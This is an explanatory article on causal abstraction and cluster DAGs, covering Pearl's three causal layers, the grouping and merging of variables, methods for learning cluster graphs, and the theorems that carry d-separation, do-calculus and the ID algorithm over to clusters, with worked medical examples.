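# Cluster DAGs and the preservation of observational, interventional and counterfactual quantities under causal abstraction

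## Causal models, the three causal layers and two ways to coarsen a model

A causal model describes mathematically how a system's variables determine one another's values. Scientists use such models to predict what a system does on its own, what it would do if someone changed part of it, and what would have happened had things gone differently. Most real systems have more variables than anyone can handle. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a litre of gas, which contains about 10²² particles; physicists reason about its temperature and pressure instead. A neuroscientist may likewise replace 100 billion neurons with the average activity of a few brain regions. Causal abstraction is the study of when a coarse model agrees with the detailed one about causes and effects. A related tool is the cluster DAG (C-DAG),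 an acyclic graph whose nodes are groups of variables.

A coarse model can match the detailed model to different degrees. It may reproduce every correlation among the coarse variables and still give the wrong prediction for an experiment. It may also predict every experiment correctly but give the wrong explanation of why a particular patient died.

### Structural causal models

The standard formal object is the structural causal model (SCM), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a 4-tuple ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩:

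- V is the set of variables that the model explains.
- U is the set of background variables, which factors outside the model determine and which nobody observes.
- F contains one function for each variable in V. The function computes that variable's value from its parents, which are other members of V, and from some of the background variables.
- P(U) is a probability distribution over the background variables.

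All the randomness comes from the background variables U. Given a joint setting u of these variables, the functions determine the values of all the others. In many applications, u represents an individual, such as one patient. The models here are acyclic, meaning that no variable affects itself through a chain of others.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the definition with an example about a drug. Z records whether a patient has hypertension, X whether the patient takes the drug, and Y whether the patient survives. Natural resistance to the disease is a background variable, and a quarter of patients have it. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and 95% of them do. Physicians give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the others. Among patients who take it, the resistant survive and the rest die. Among those who do not, 70% of the resistant and 30% of the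 rest survive.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and P(U) unchanged. The potential response Y_x(u) is the value that Y then takes at background state u. For a resistant patient who did not take the drug, Y_{X=1}(u) = 1, meaning that the patient would have survived with it.

### The three causal layers

An SCM fixes three families of probabilities, which this literature calls the layers of Pearl's causal hierarchy. The richest is the counterfactual layer, L3. It contains joint probabilities of potential responses under several interventions, all evaluated at the same background state:

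**L3:** P(Y_x = y, …, Z_w = z) = the sum of P(u) over every u with Y_x(u) = y, …, Z_w(u) = z

The interventional layer, L2, is the case of a single intervention, and the observational layer, L1, is the case of none:

**L2:** P(Y_x = y) = the sum of P(u) over every u with Y_x(u) = y

**L1:** P(Y = y) = the sum of P(u) over every u with Y(u) = y

Many authors write the L2 quantity as P(y | do(x)). Because L3 keeps u the same, it can express questions about one patient under two treatments, whereas an experiment can give each patient only one.

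In the drug model, the three causal layers support different conclusions. At L1, 74% of those who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks beneficial. At L2, 25% would survive if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did, so the drug does harm on average. It looked beneficial at L1 because physicians gave it mostly to patients with hypertension, all of whom are resistant. L3 shows that the physicians were choosing well, since only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 89% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it.

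### What one causal layer leaves open about the next

L3 determines L2, and L2 determines L1, because each lower layer is a special case of the one above it. A lower layer need not determine a higher one, even in tiny models. Let U1 be a fair coin and let U2 equal 1 with probability 0.1. In model A, X = U1, and Y equals X unless U2 = 1, when it takes the opposite value. In model B, Y = U1, and X equals Y unless U2 = 1, when it takes the opposite value.

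| Quantity | Model A: X causes Y | Model B: Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1, Y = 1) and P(X = 0, Y = 0) | 0.45 each | 0.45 each |
| P(X = 1, Y = 0) and P(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.05 each | 0.05 each |
| P(Y_{X=1} = 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| P(X_{Y=1} = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

No quantity of observational data can tell A from B, and yet setting X to 1 changes Y in the first and does nothing to it in the second. (Bareinboim and colleagues use chains of three variables for the same purpose; two are enough.)

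A second pair of models from Bareinboim and colleagues separates L2 from L3. In the first, treatment X and recovery Y are independent fair coin flips. In the second, Y = U2 for treated patients and Y = 1 − U2 for untreated ones, where U2 is a fair coin flip. Under either model, a randomised trial would find a recovery rate of one half in both arms. But a patient who received the treatment and died would also have died without it under the first model, and would certainly have survived without it under the second, because there the treatment reverses every patient's outcome without changing the average.

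Such gaps are the norm. A causal layer collapses to a lower one, relative to an SCM M, if every SCM over the same observed variables that agrees with M on the lower causal layer also agrees with M on the higher one. Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved that the SCMs with any such collapse form a set of measure zero, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has probability 0 of having such a collapse. L2 never collapses to L1, but L3 collapses to L2 in special models, such as one where X is a coin flip and Y copies it without error. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that even in simple binary models with n variables, a full description of a higher causal layer can require on the order of n² bits beyond a full description of the lower one.

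The theorem concerns people who have data but do not know the mechanisms. Anyone who has the complete SCM can compute all three causal layers directly. Scientists are usually between these extremes, since they know something about the mechanisms but cannot write down the functions.

### Causal diagrams and identifiability

A causal diagram records such partial knowledge. It has a node for each variable in V and an arrow from V_j to V_i whenever V_j is an argument of the function for V_i. A dashed two-headed edge connects two variables whenever their functions share a background variable or depend on correlated background variables. The diagram does not specify the form of the functions.

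The two-headed edges matter because unobserved common causes produce correlation without causation. Suppose someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. A sum of 2 implies a difference of 0, so the two numbers are dependent. But misreporting the sum as 2 doesn't change the difference, which is still 0 with probability 1/6. The correct diagram therefore has a two-headed edge and no arrow between the sum and the difference.

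An effect P(y | do(x)) is identifiable from the observational distribution and a diagram if all SCMs with this diagram and distribution give the same value for it. The formal definition also requires all observational probabilities to be positive. The data and the diagram are then enough to compute the effect, whatever the SCM's functions are.

The drug model shows how this can work. Its diagram has arrows from Z to X and from X to Y, and a two-headed edge between Z and Y, because resistance influences both. Apart from the effect of X itself, the only connection between X and Y runs through Z. A researcher can therefore compare patients within each value of Z and average the results, a procedure known as back-door adjustment:

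P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

Among patients who took the drug, all of those with hypertension survived, but only about 1.64% of the others did. Hypertension occurs in 23.75% of the population, so the formula gives 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25. This is the true survival rate if everyone were given the drug, far below the raw rate of 74%.

No such formula exists when the graph has both an arrow from X to Y and a two-headed edge between them. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this with two SCMs in which X copies a hidden coin and Y depends on X, the coin and other background variables. The two models' functions for Y differ only when X and the coin have different values. Without an intervention, X always equals the coin, so both models produce identical data. Setting X to 1 makes it differ from the coin half of the time, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is then 5/8 in one model and 1/4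 in the other.

### Grouping variables and merging values

There are two ways to make an SCM coarser, and they lose different things. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe an economist who wants to know how general spending affects average income. Her data list consumer spending, investment, government spending, imports and exports for each country. She can first group the variables, treating all five as a single node. A value of the new node is still a list of five numbers, so the data are as detailed as before. But she loses the arrows among the five variables and can no longer intervene on one of them alone.

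She can then keep only the total, gross domestic product. This is value merging, because many lists of five numbers now count as one value of the node. Xia and Bareinboim call the two operations intervariable and intravariable clustering. An abstraction function, tau, combines them by mapping each joint value of the fine variables to a value of the coarse ones.

Their other example, from nutrition, groups grams of carbohydrate C, fat F and protein P into one node, with calories given by 4C + 9F + 4P. A meal of only five grams of carbohydrate and a meal of only five grams of protein each contain 20 calories. With grouping alone, the two meals remain distinct values of the node and may have different effects on body weight. If values with equal calories are then merged, both meals have the same value in the coarse model, which therefore has no probability for the first meal alone.

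Merging variables can therefore leave an intervention without a single effect, a problem that grouping avoids because it keeps the value of each variable. Rubenstein and colleagues recall that medical researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and obtained contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the disease. Two diets may raise the total by the same amount, one through LDL and the other through HDL, and push the risk in opposite directions, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect.

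### Preservation and inference

Much of the literature conflates two questions about coarse models. The preservation question is whether a fine model and a coarse model, related by a function tau, give the same answers. The inference question is what a coarse graph and data about the fine system determine about the unknown fine model.

Models A and B above can serve for both, with a tau that leaves every value unchanged. If A is the true model and B is its proposed replacement, B preserves all of L1 but does not preserve L2. Checking preservation requires both models. A researcher who has seen neither model can still infer that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9 from the table of joint probabilities and a causal graph in which X causes Y and they have no unobserved common cause. The table alone is not enough for this inference.

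Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) proved in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* that if a grouping creates no cycles, some SCM over the groups matches the fine model on every statement about the groups, at all three causal layers. But the coarse graph may also fit other fine models in which the effect of interest has a different value. The data and graph are then not enough to determine which coarse SCM is the matching one.

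Work on these questions has separate origins. In *Learning Structures of Bayesian Networks for Variable Groups* (2015; conference version *Bayesian Networks for Variable Groups*, 2016), Parviainen and Kaski studied Bayesian networks (graphs that encode conditional independence) whose nodes are groups of variables. They found that independencies between groups support only very limited causal conclusions on their own.

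Rubenstein and colleagues called a coarse model an exact transformation of a fine one if each allowed intervention on the fine model has a coarse counterpart that produces the same distribution over the coarse variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that this definition is too permissive. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other, given suitably chosen probabilities. Their own notion, tau-abstraction, uses tau to determine which interventions correspond and requires the two models to agree at every background state, so whether it holds does not depend on the probabilities.

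Xia and Bareinboim build on these definitions but call them declarative, because checking them requires both models and in practice neither is available. They therefore define agreement separately for each quantity, which they call Q-tau consistency, and ask which of those quantities a researcher can learn from limited data.

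## What a cluster DAG says and where one comes from

Hospital records contain laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnoses and demographic data, and medical knowledge is not yet complete enough to draw a causal diagram of all these variables. Researchers often know something about groups of variables, for example that everything in one group happened before a prescription. A cluster DAG lets them use this knowledge without specifying how the variables within a group affect one another.

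### The definition

Anand and colleagues define a C-DAG relative to a causal diagram G over a set of variables V. A partition C = {C₁, …, C_k} puts every variable in exactly one cluster, and a cluster may consist of a single variable. The graph G_C has the clusters as its nodes and follows two rules for edges:

1. There is an arrow C_i → C_j if some variable in C_i is a parent, in G, of some variable in C_j.
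2. There is a dashed two-headed edge between C_i and C_j if G has a two-headed edge between some variable in C_i and some variable in C_j.

If G_C contains no cycles, then C is an admissible partition of V and G_C is a C-DAG compatible with G. Only arrows count towards a cycle. An intervention on a cluster sets all of its variables at once, as *From Local to Cluster* (2026) makes explicit.

Many diagrams can yield the same C-DAG. These are called its compatible diagrams, and the C-DAG represents all of them. For example, the C-DAG X → Z → Y, where Z contains Z1 and Z2, is compatible with the chain X → Z1 → Z2 → Y, in which X affects Y. It is also compatible with a diagram that has only the arrows X → Z1 and Z2 → Y, in which X has no effect on Y. We can't tell from the C-DAG which diagram is true, because it doesn't show how Z1 and Z2 are connected.

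An arrow between two clusters is thus a weaker claim than a missing edge, since a single pair of variables is enough to produce an arrow, while a missing edge rules out every edge between members of the two clusters. In *Effect Identification in Cluster Causal Diagrams*, an earlier version of the same paper, Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) proved that a directed path between variables in different clusters implies a corresponding directed path between the clusters. So if a C-DAG has no directed path from C_i to C_j, no variable in C_i affects any variable in C_j.

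Anand and colleagues proved that a C-DAG is a Bayesian network over the clusters whenever the underlying diagram is one over the variables, so one can read conditional independencies between clusters from it. This needed proof because the definition only specifies how to draw the graph, and conditioning on a cluster means conditioning on all of its variables. Some of these may be common effects of other variables, and conditioning on a common effect can make its causes dependent.

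### Three ways to group the variables in a stroke study

Their running example concerns the effect of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, on strokes. The causal diagram has seven variables. X is whether a patient takes lisinopril, and Y is whether the patient has a stroke. Four variables describe the patient before treatment: A is age, B is blood pressure, C is comorbidities (other illnesses) and D is medication history. S is sleep quality. The arrows include D → X, B → C and X → S. Sleep quality also affects the risk of stroke, so S lies on a path from the drug to the outcome.

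Suppose a data scientist puts the four pre-treatment variables into one cluster, Z = {A, B, C, D}, and leaves X, S and Y on their own. The resulting C-DAG has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y, X → S and S → Y, and two-headed edges between Z and X and between Z and Y. It has no cycle, so the partition is admissible. It also has no edge between Z and S, which is a substantial assumption because it means that age and blood pressure have no direct effect on sleep.

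A different partition groups sleep quality with blood pressure, W = {S, B}, and age with comorbidities, Z = {A, C}, while X, D and Y each form their own cluster. X → S produces the arrow X → W, B → C produces W → Z, and D → X is unchanged. No arrow leads from W or Z back to X or D, so this partition is admissible too. But it discards the data scientist's knowledge that blood pressure in this study precedes the prescription, because the arrow X → W also fits diagrams in which lisinopril changes blood pressure. The loss matters because the effect of X on Y is identifiable from the C-DAG with Z = {A, B, C, D} but not from this one.

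Moving medication history into Z, so that W = {S, B} and Z = {A, C, D}, makes the partition inadmissible:

- X → W, because lisinopril affects sleep quality (X → S).
- W → Z, because blood pressure affects comorbidities (B → C).
- Z → X, because medication history affects the prescription (D → X).

Together these arrows form the cycle X → W → Z → X. The original diagram has no such cycle, since sleep quality does not affect blood pressure and comorbidities do not affect medication history. The cycle appears only because each cluster joins the end of one arrow to the start of another. Anand and colleagues exclude such partitions because the standard tools of causal inference require acyclic graphs. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes and colleagues, 2025) later removed this restriction.

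### How C-DAGs differ from other coarse graphs

Several older kinds of graph also simplify a causal diagram or represent many diagrams at once. A latent projection removes variables from a diagram, then adds an arrow where a directed path ran through removed variables and a two-headed edge where a removed variable was a common cause. Removing Z1 and Z2 from the chain X → Z1 → Z2 → Y gives X → Y. Removing them from a diagram with only the edges X → Z1 and Z2 → Y leaves no edge. Grouping Z1 and Z2 into a cluster Z gives X → Z → Y in both cases. Only the projection distinguishes the two diagrams, but it can no longer use data on Z, which the C-DAG keeps as an observed node. *Clustering and Structural Robustness in Causal Diagrams* (Tikka, Helske and Karvanen, 2021) shows that an effect can also be identifiable after one operation but not the other.

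Chain graphs combine arrows with undirected edges. Ancestral graphs describe the observed part of a system with hidden variables, and their arrows run from ancestors to descendants. Researchers use both to represent collections of diagrams that are equivalent in some respect, typically because they imply the same conditional independencies. The diagrams compatible with a C-DAG share the pattern of edges between clusters but need not be equivalent in this way. For example, X and Y are independent in one of the two diagrams above and generally dependent in the other. Researchers can therefore sometimes use observational data to distinguish compatible diagrams, so a C-DAG can serve as a starting point in the search for the full diagram.

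### Why nobody checks the compatible diagrams one by one

A conclusion from a C-DAG is safe only if it holds in every compatible diagram. Testing whether the effect is identifiable in each diagram and comparing the answers is infeasible, because the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the size of a cluster.

The lisinopril C-DAG with Z = {A, B, C, D} covers a study with seven variables and has about 1.76 billion compatible diagrams, too many to check by hand. There are 543 acyclic ways to draw arrows among the four variables in Z and 2⁶ = 64 ways to place two-headed edges among them. Each of the four edges that connect Z to X or Y can come from any non-empty subset of Z, which gives 15 possibilities per edge and 543 × 64 × 15⁴ diagrams in total. For a cluster of ten variables, the internal arrows alone allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so methods for C-DAGs are useful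 only if they work directly on the coarse graph.

### Building a C-DAG from expert knowledge

A C-DAG is defined from a causal diagram, but in practice people build one because they do not have the diagram. Anand and colleagues describe how a data scientist could build the lisinopril C-DAG. She knows that age, blood pressure, comorbidities and medication history precede both the prescription and any stroke, and she suspects that some of them influence each, so she draws Z → X and Z → Y. She also suspects unobserved common causes, so she adds the two-headed edges. She knows that sleep quality was measured after treatment and lies between the drug and the outcome.

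She draws some of these edges only because she suspects they exist, whereas the definition requires that they do. A formula that correctly computes an effect in a graph with an extra edge remains correct if the edge turns out to be absent, but leaving out an edge that does exist can make the formula wrong. However, every added edge and every enlarged cluster allows more diagrams and makes an effect less likely to be identifiable. Anand and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how little a graph assumes and how much it can identify. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (2026) notes that an acyclic grouping can still destroy identifiability, so checking for cycles is not enough to show that a grouping preserves it.

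Time order determines the directions of arrows but not which edges are missing. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (Ruiz de Vargas, Padh and Kilbertus, 2025) compares C-DAGs with tiered background knowledge, which sorts variables into an ordered series of groups and forbids arrows from later groups to earlier ones. In its example from cell biology, two sets of genes, the p53 and Wnt pathways, both regulate the cell cycle. Tiers would have to place one pathway before the other, and would then allow edges between them. A C-DAG can have arrows from both pathways to the cell cycle and no edge between the pathways. It can also include unobserved common causes of different clusters, which tiers cannot.

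### Learning a C-DAG from data

When experts know which variables belong together but not how the groups affect one another, an algorithm can look for the edges between groups. *Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Markovian Systems* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives a sound and complete method for clusters that the user supplies, assuming there are no unobserved common causes. A companion paper, *Causal Discovery over Clusters of Variables in Non-Markovian Systems*, extends the approach to systems that have them. As with single variables, observational data usually leave some edges undirected. The method for systems without unobserved common causes also requires an admissible partition but cannot test whether it has been given one. *GO-Based Clustering for Learning Cluster-Level Causal Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026) identifies this as a bottleneck in work on genes.

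Other methods learn the clusters as well. *Joint Causal Structure and Cluster Discovery Using Variational Inference* (2026) estimates a probability distribution over C-DAGs from observational data, since a finite sample may fit several of them. Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, use experimental data instead. Their method works even if the variables each experiment manipulated are unknown.

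They first study which partitions are admissible for a given diagram without two-headed edges. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, only groupings of consecutive variables are admissible, which leaves 8 of the 15 possible partitions. Overlaying two admissible partitions, so that variables stay together only if both partitions group them, always gives another admissible partition. Merging clusters, however, can make a partition inadmissible. With the arrows 1 → 2 and 3 → 4, one may group 1 with 4, or 2 with 3, but doing both creates a cycle.

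Madaleno and colleagues single out an admissible partition that experiments can reveal. Two variables belong to the same cluster if exactly the same manipulated variables are upstream of them, counting a manipulated variable as upstream of itself. Suppose 1 and 2 both cause 3, 3 causes 4, and there is one experiment on 1 and another on 2. Both experiments affect 3 and 4, so the clusters are {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. The clusters cannot form a cycle. Any manipulated variable upstream of a cause is also upstream of its effects, so the clusters in a cycle would all have the same manipulated variables upstream and would be a single cluster.

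The algorithm, RePaRe, starts with all variables in one cluster. For each variable and experiment, it tests whether the variable's average differs from what it is without intervention. It then splits any cluster whose members respond to different experiments. After each split, it tests which of the new clusters depend on their neighbours when other relevant clusters are held fixed, and draws arrows accordingly.

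Three assumptions guarantee that the experimental distributions determine this C-DAG:

- The distributions factorise according to the coarse graph.
- The clusters have no conditional independencies beyond those the graph implies.
- Every manipulation changes the distribution of each variable downstream of it.

Madaleno and colleagues state that, for Gaussian data, the algorithm finds the correct graph as the sample grows. Its tests compare averages, so it would miss an experiment that changed only a variable's spread. Madaleno and colleagues note that other tests could replace these.

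In simulations with ten variables, accuracy rose steadily with sample size. It fell with more experiments, because more experiments define finer clusters, which are harder to recover. Graphs with more than 50 variables needed over 10,000 samples per experiment to maintain performance.

Madaleno and colleagues also tested RePaRe on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with known causal structure, using 20 of its settings and sensor readings. With five experiments treated separately, it recovered the clusters perfectly and found 80% of the true arrows, with no false ones. It took 0.13 seconds. Three established algorithms took between 0.4 and 536 seconds and were less accurate, but they had the harder task of recovering the graph over all 20 variables. RePaRe's clusters also depend on the choice of experiments. Six settings that are independent of one another ended up in one cluster because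 none of the experiments affected them.

### Using a C-DAG to find the full diagram

Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues reverse the task, taking a C-DAG as known and searching for the diagram over the individual variables. They build on the PC algorithm, which starts with an edge between every pair of variables. PC deletes an edge when it finds that the two variables are independent given some set of other variables, and then directs as many of the remaining edges as it can.

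Their version, Cluster-PC, begins by deleting every edge between variables whose clusters are not adjacent in the C-DAG and directing every edge between adjacent clusters as in the C-DAG. It then works through the clusters from causes to effects, which reduces the number of variable sets to test. For instance, if the whole C-DAG is C₁ → C₂, it can test two variables in C₁ without using any variables in C₂.

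With perfect independence tests, Cluster-PC would return the same graph as running PC and adding the knowledge from the C-DAG afterwards. Its advantage lies in finite samples, where each test can go wrong. Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 12,600 simulated graphs:

| Average result | PC | Cluster-PC |
|---|---|---|
| Reported edges that exist | 79.8% | 74.9% |
| True edges found | 63.6% | 69.6% |
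| Reported arrows that are correct | 54.6% | 66.6% |
| True arrows found | 33.9% | 58.7% |
| Independence tests | 10,170 | 5,991 |

Cluster-PC found more of the true edges than PC but also reported more false ones. Its largest gains are in the direction of edges. Part of these gains must come from the C-DAG, which gives the direction of every edge between clusters and which PC was not given. The comparison also assumes that the C-DAG is correct. If the C-DAG wrongly omits an edge between two clusters, Cluster-PC deletes all edges between their members at the start and never restores them.

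For systems with unobserved common causes, the same team adapted FCI, the counterpart of PC for this setting. Given perfect tests, everything Cluster-FCI outputs about edges is correct, but it can miss some edge information that the data and the C-DAG together determine. In simulations that allowed unobserved common causes of different clusters, it needed 918 tests on average, against 1,585 for FCI and 1,746 for a tiered version of FCI. All three were inaccurate, with Cluster-FCI finding only 16% of the true arrows, FCI 10% and the tiered version 14%. When the unobserved causes acted only within clusters, Cluster-FCI and the tiered version both found about half of the arrows, and Cluster-FCI again needed little more than half as many tests as the tiered version.

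## What can be inferred from a cluster DAG at each causal layer

Anand and colleagues proved seven theorems about C-DAGs that let a researcher apply standard tools of causal inference to a graph of clusters and trust that the conclusions hold in every compatible diagram. Each causal layer has its own tools and its own assumption about the unknown fine model. At L1, the observational probabilities must factorise according to the true diagram. At L2, the interventional probabilities must do so too. At L3, an SCM must have generated the data. Each assumption implies the ones before it, so a researcher who doesn't want to assume an SCM can still use the results for L1 and L2.

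### L1: independence between clusters

The main tool at L1 is d-separation, a test for reading conditional independencies from a graph. It concerns paths, which are sequences of connected edges that may point in any direction. A node on a path is a collider if both neighbouring edges have an arrowhead at it, as at Z in X → Z ← Y. A two-headed edge has an arrowhead at each end. Given a set of nodes to condition on, a path is closed if it contains either of the following:

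- a non-collider that belongs to the set;
- a collider that does not belong to the set and has no descendants in it.

All other paths are open. Two sets of nodes are d-separated if every path between them is closed, and they are then independent given the conditioning set.

Anand and colleagues use the same definition of d-separation for C-DAGs, with clusters as the nodes. Their Theorem 1 shows that if two sets of clusters are d-separated in the C-DAG, they are d-separated in every compatible diagram. It also shows that if they are not d-separated in the C-DAG, they are not d-separated in at least one compatible diagram.

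The proof of the first half depends on how a path can pass through a cluster Z. Suppose the path in the C-DAG is X → Z → Y and the conditioning set contains Z. In any compatible diagram, a corresponding path must leave Z along an arrow from some member of Z to Y. That member is in the conditioning set and is not a collider on the path, so the path is closed.

Now suppose that the path is X → Z ← Y and the conditioning set contains neither Z nor any descendant of Z. A corresponding path has an arrowhead pointing into Z at both ends of its stretch through the cluster, so two arrowheads must meet at some member of Z, which is then a collider. This member and all its descendants lie in Z or in clusters downstream of Z, so none of them is in the conditioning set and the path is closed. Neither argument depends on how the members of Z are connected.

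A path that is open in the C-DAG, however, may be open or closed in a compatible diagram. With no conditioning, the path X ↔ Z → Y is open in the C-DAG because the cluster Z, which contains Z1, Z2 and Z3, is not a collider. In one compatible diagram, X ↔ Z1 → Z2 ← Z3 → Y, the path is closed because Z2 is a collider. Reversing the arrow between Z2 and Z3 gives another compatible diagram, X ↔ Z1 → Z2 → Z3 → Y, where the path is open. Similarly, conditioning on a collider cluster Z opens the path X → Z ← Y in the C-DAG, but X and Y remain independent if X affects only Z1, Y affects only Z2, and nothing connects Z1 and Z2.

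A C-DAG is wrong if two clusters that are d-separated in the graph are dependent in the data. It may still be right if clusters connected by an open path are independent in the data, because the true diagram may be one in which that path is closed.

Theorem 2 concerns the whole observational distribution. If it factorises according to the diagram over the variables, then it also factorises according to the C-DAG:

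P(c) = Σ_u P(u) Π_k P(c_k | pa(C_k), u_k)

Here c_k is the joint value of cluster C_k, pa(C_k) is the joint value of its parent clusters, and u_k is the value of the background variables that affect C_k. Two clusters share background variables exactly when a two-headed edge connects them.

A small example without unobserved common causes shows why this works. Let the diagram have the arrows Z1 → Z2, Z1 → X, Z2 → Y and X → Y, and let Z = {Z1, Z2}. The distribution is then

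P(z1) P(z2 | z1) P(x | z1) P(y | x, z2) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

The first two factors multiply to P(z). The third can condition on all of Z because X is independent of Z2 given Z1, and the fourth can because Y is independent of Z1 given X and Z2. The general proof orders the clusters from causes to effects, then orders the variables within each cluster. It conditions each variable's factor on the earlier members of its own cluster, all members of the parent clusters and all background variables that affect its cluster. The added conditioning doesn't change the factor's value, and the factors within each cluster then multiply to the one the theorem requires.

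Working with clusters makes estimation harder. In the example, a researcher who knew the full diagram could estimate P(x | z1), while one who knows only the C-DAG must estimate P(x | z1, z2). A cluster of ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 joint values, many of which may be rare in the data.

### L2: interventions on clusters

Models A and B in the first section fit the same observational data but predict different effects of interventions, and the same can happen with clusters. Anand and colleagues give six diagrams that produce the same distribution over the clusters X, Y and Z but belong to three different C-DAGs. P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x) under one C-DAG, equals P(y) under another because X has no effect on Y, and is not identifiable under the third. The theorems for L2 therefore need the stronger assumption that the arrows of the underlying diagram correctly describe the effects of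 interventions.

Reasoning about interventions involves removing edges from a graph. For example, setting a cluster X to a fixed value makes its usual causes irrelevant, so one removes all edges with an arrowhead at X. Lemma 1 states that removing edges directly from the C-DAG gives the same result as removing the corresponding edges from any compatible diagram and then grouping its variables. This holds because an edge into X in the C-DAG comes only from edges into members of X in the diagram, and intervening on the whole cluster removes all of these. The intervention also removes the edges between members of X, but the C-DAG never contained those.

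Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(·), usually with the aim of reaching an expression without it. Let X, Y, T and W be disjoint sets of clusters. Each rule applies if X and W together d-separate Y from T in a graph with certain edges removed:

1. **Dropping an observation.** P(y | do(x), t, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if the d-separation holds in the C-DAG without the edges into X.
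2. **Replacing an intervention with an observation.** P(y | do(x), do(t), w) = P(y | do(x), t, w), if it holds in the C-DAG without the edges into X and the arrows out of T.
3. **Dropping an intervention.** P(y | do(x), do(t), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if it holds in the C-DAG without the edges into X and without the edges into those clusters of T that are not ancestors of W once the edges into X are gone.

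The C-DAG for the lisinopril study illustrates each rule. X is the drug, S is sleep quality, Y is stroke and Z contains the four pre-treatment variables. Rule 1 gives P(s | do(x), z) = P(s | do(x)), so once the treatment is set, the pre-treatment variables do not help predict sleep quality. Rule 2 gives P(s | do(x)) = P(s | x), so the observed association between the drug and sleep quality is entirely causal. Rule 3 gives P(z | do(x)) = P(z), since prescribing the drug cannot change what came before it. All three results depend on the absence of certain edges from the C-DAG, and the first two require that there is no edge between Z and S.

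By Theorem 3, any equation derived from these rules in a C-DAG holds for the true model, whichever compatible diagram is correct. The proof uses Lemma 1 to show that removing edges from the C-DAG matches removing them from the diagram, and Theorem 1 to carry d-separation over from the C-DAG to the diagram. The ordinary rule for diagrams then applies.

A cluster in a C-DAG counts as an ancestor of W even if only one of its members affects W. Rule 3 may therefore keep edges that a researcher with the full diagram could remove. This makes the rule conservative but still sound, because removing edges from a graph preserves any d-separation between clusters.

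Theorem 4 is the converse. If a rule does not apply in the C-DAG, it also does not apply in at least one compatible diagram, so no method based only on the C-DAG can safely use it.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) uses category theory to generalize Theorems 2, 3 and 5. It also allows coarse graphs to omit some nodes. A researcher may delete a node that has at most one child, but must then draw arrows from the node's parents to any child it has. Do-calculus on the resulting graph still gives correct answers about the fine model. Common causes cannot be deleted, because the graph would then fail to account for the correlation between their effects.

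Theorem 5 extends the factorisation of Theorem 2 to interventions. Setting the clusters in X removes their factors and leaves all the others unchanged:

P(c \ x | do(x)) = Σ_u P(u) Π_{k: C_k not in X} P(c_k | pa(C_k), u_k)

In the example with Z1 and Z2, intervening on X removes the factor P(x | z) and leaves P(z) P(y | x, z). Summing over z gives the back-door formula, P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), with a whole cluster as the adjustment variable. The formula is correct whether Z1 affects Z2, Z2 affects Z1 or neither affects the other.

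### The ID algorithm on clusters

The ID algorithm systematically determines which rules of do-calculus to apply and in what order, which do-calculus itself leaves open. Given a graph and an effect, it either returns a formula for the effect in terms of observational probabilities or fails. The algorithm is sound and complete for C-DAGs (Theorem 6). Soundness means that any formula it returns is correct in every diagram compatible with the C-DAG.

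The algorithm discards nodes that are not ancestors of the outcome and divides the rest into c-components, which are groups of nodes connected by two-headed edges. It then tries to compute a separate factor for each c-component.

The effect of lisinopril on strokes shows how this works. The C-DAG has two-headed edges between Z and X and between Z and Y, so its c-components are {X, Z, Y} and {S}. Removing X from the graph leaves the c-components {Z, Y} and {S}, and the effect becomes

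P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s P(s | x) Σ_z P(z, y | do(x, s))

The first factor is available from the data. The second still contains an intervention. To remove it, the algorithm starts from the factor for the original c-component {X, Z, Y}:

P(x′, z, y | do(s)) = P(z) P(x′ | z) P(y | x′, z, s)

Within this group, X has no effect on Z or Y, because the drug affects strokes only through S. The algorithm may therefore sum over x′ to obtain P(z, y | do(x, s)). Summing over z as well, and using the fact that Z and S are independent given X, simplifies the result to

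P(y | do(x)) = Σ_s P(s | x) Σ_{x′} P(y | x′, s) P(x′)

This formula, known as front-door adjustment, combines the drug's effect on sleep quality with the effect of sleep quality on stroke risk. It adjusts the second effect for the treatment actually received, which corrects for confounding. The formula does not include Z, so a researcher could estimate the drug's effect on stroke without data on age, blood pressure, comorbidities or medication history. Someone who knew the complete diagram could instead use back-door adjustment for blood pressure and medication history. Both formulas give the same answer if that diagram is the true one, but only the front-door formula is valid in every diagram compatible with the C-DAG.

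Soundness holds because grouping preserves the structure that the two operations use. Directed paths between variables in different clusters carry over to the C-DAG, as the previous section explained. If two variables belong to the same c-component of the diagram, their clusters also belong to the same c-component of the C-DAG. Each step on the clusters is therefore a valid step on the variables inside them.

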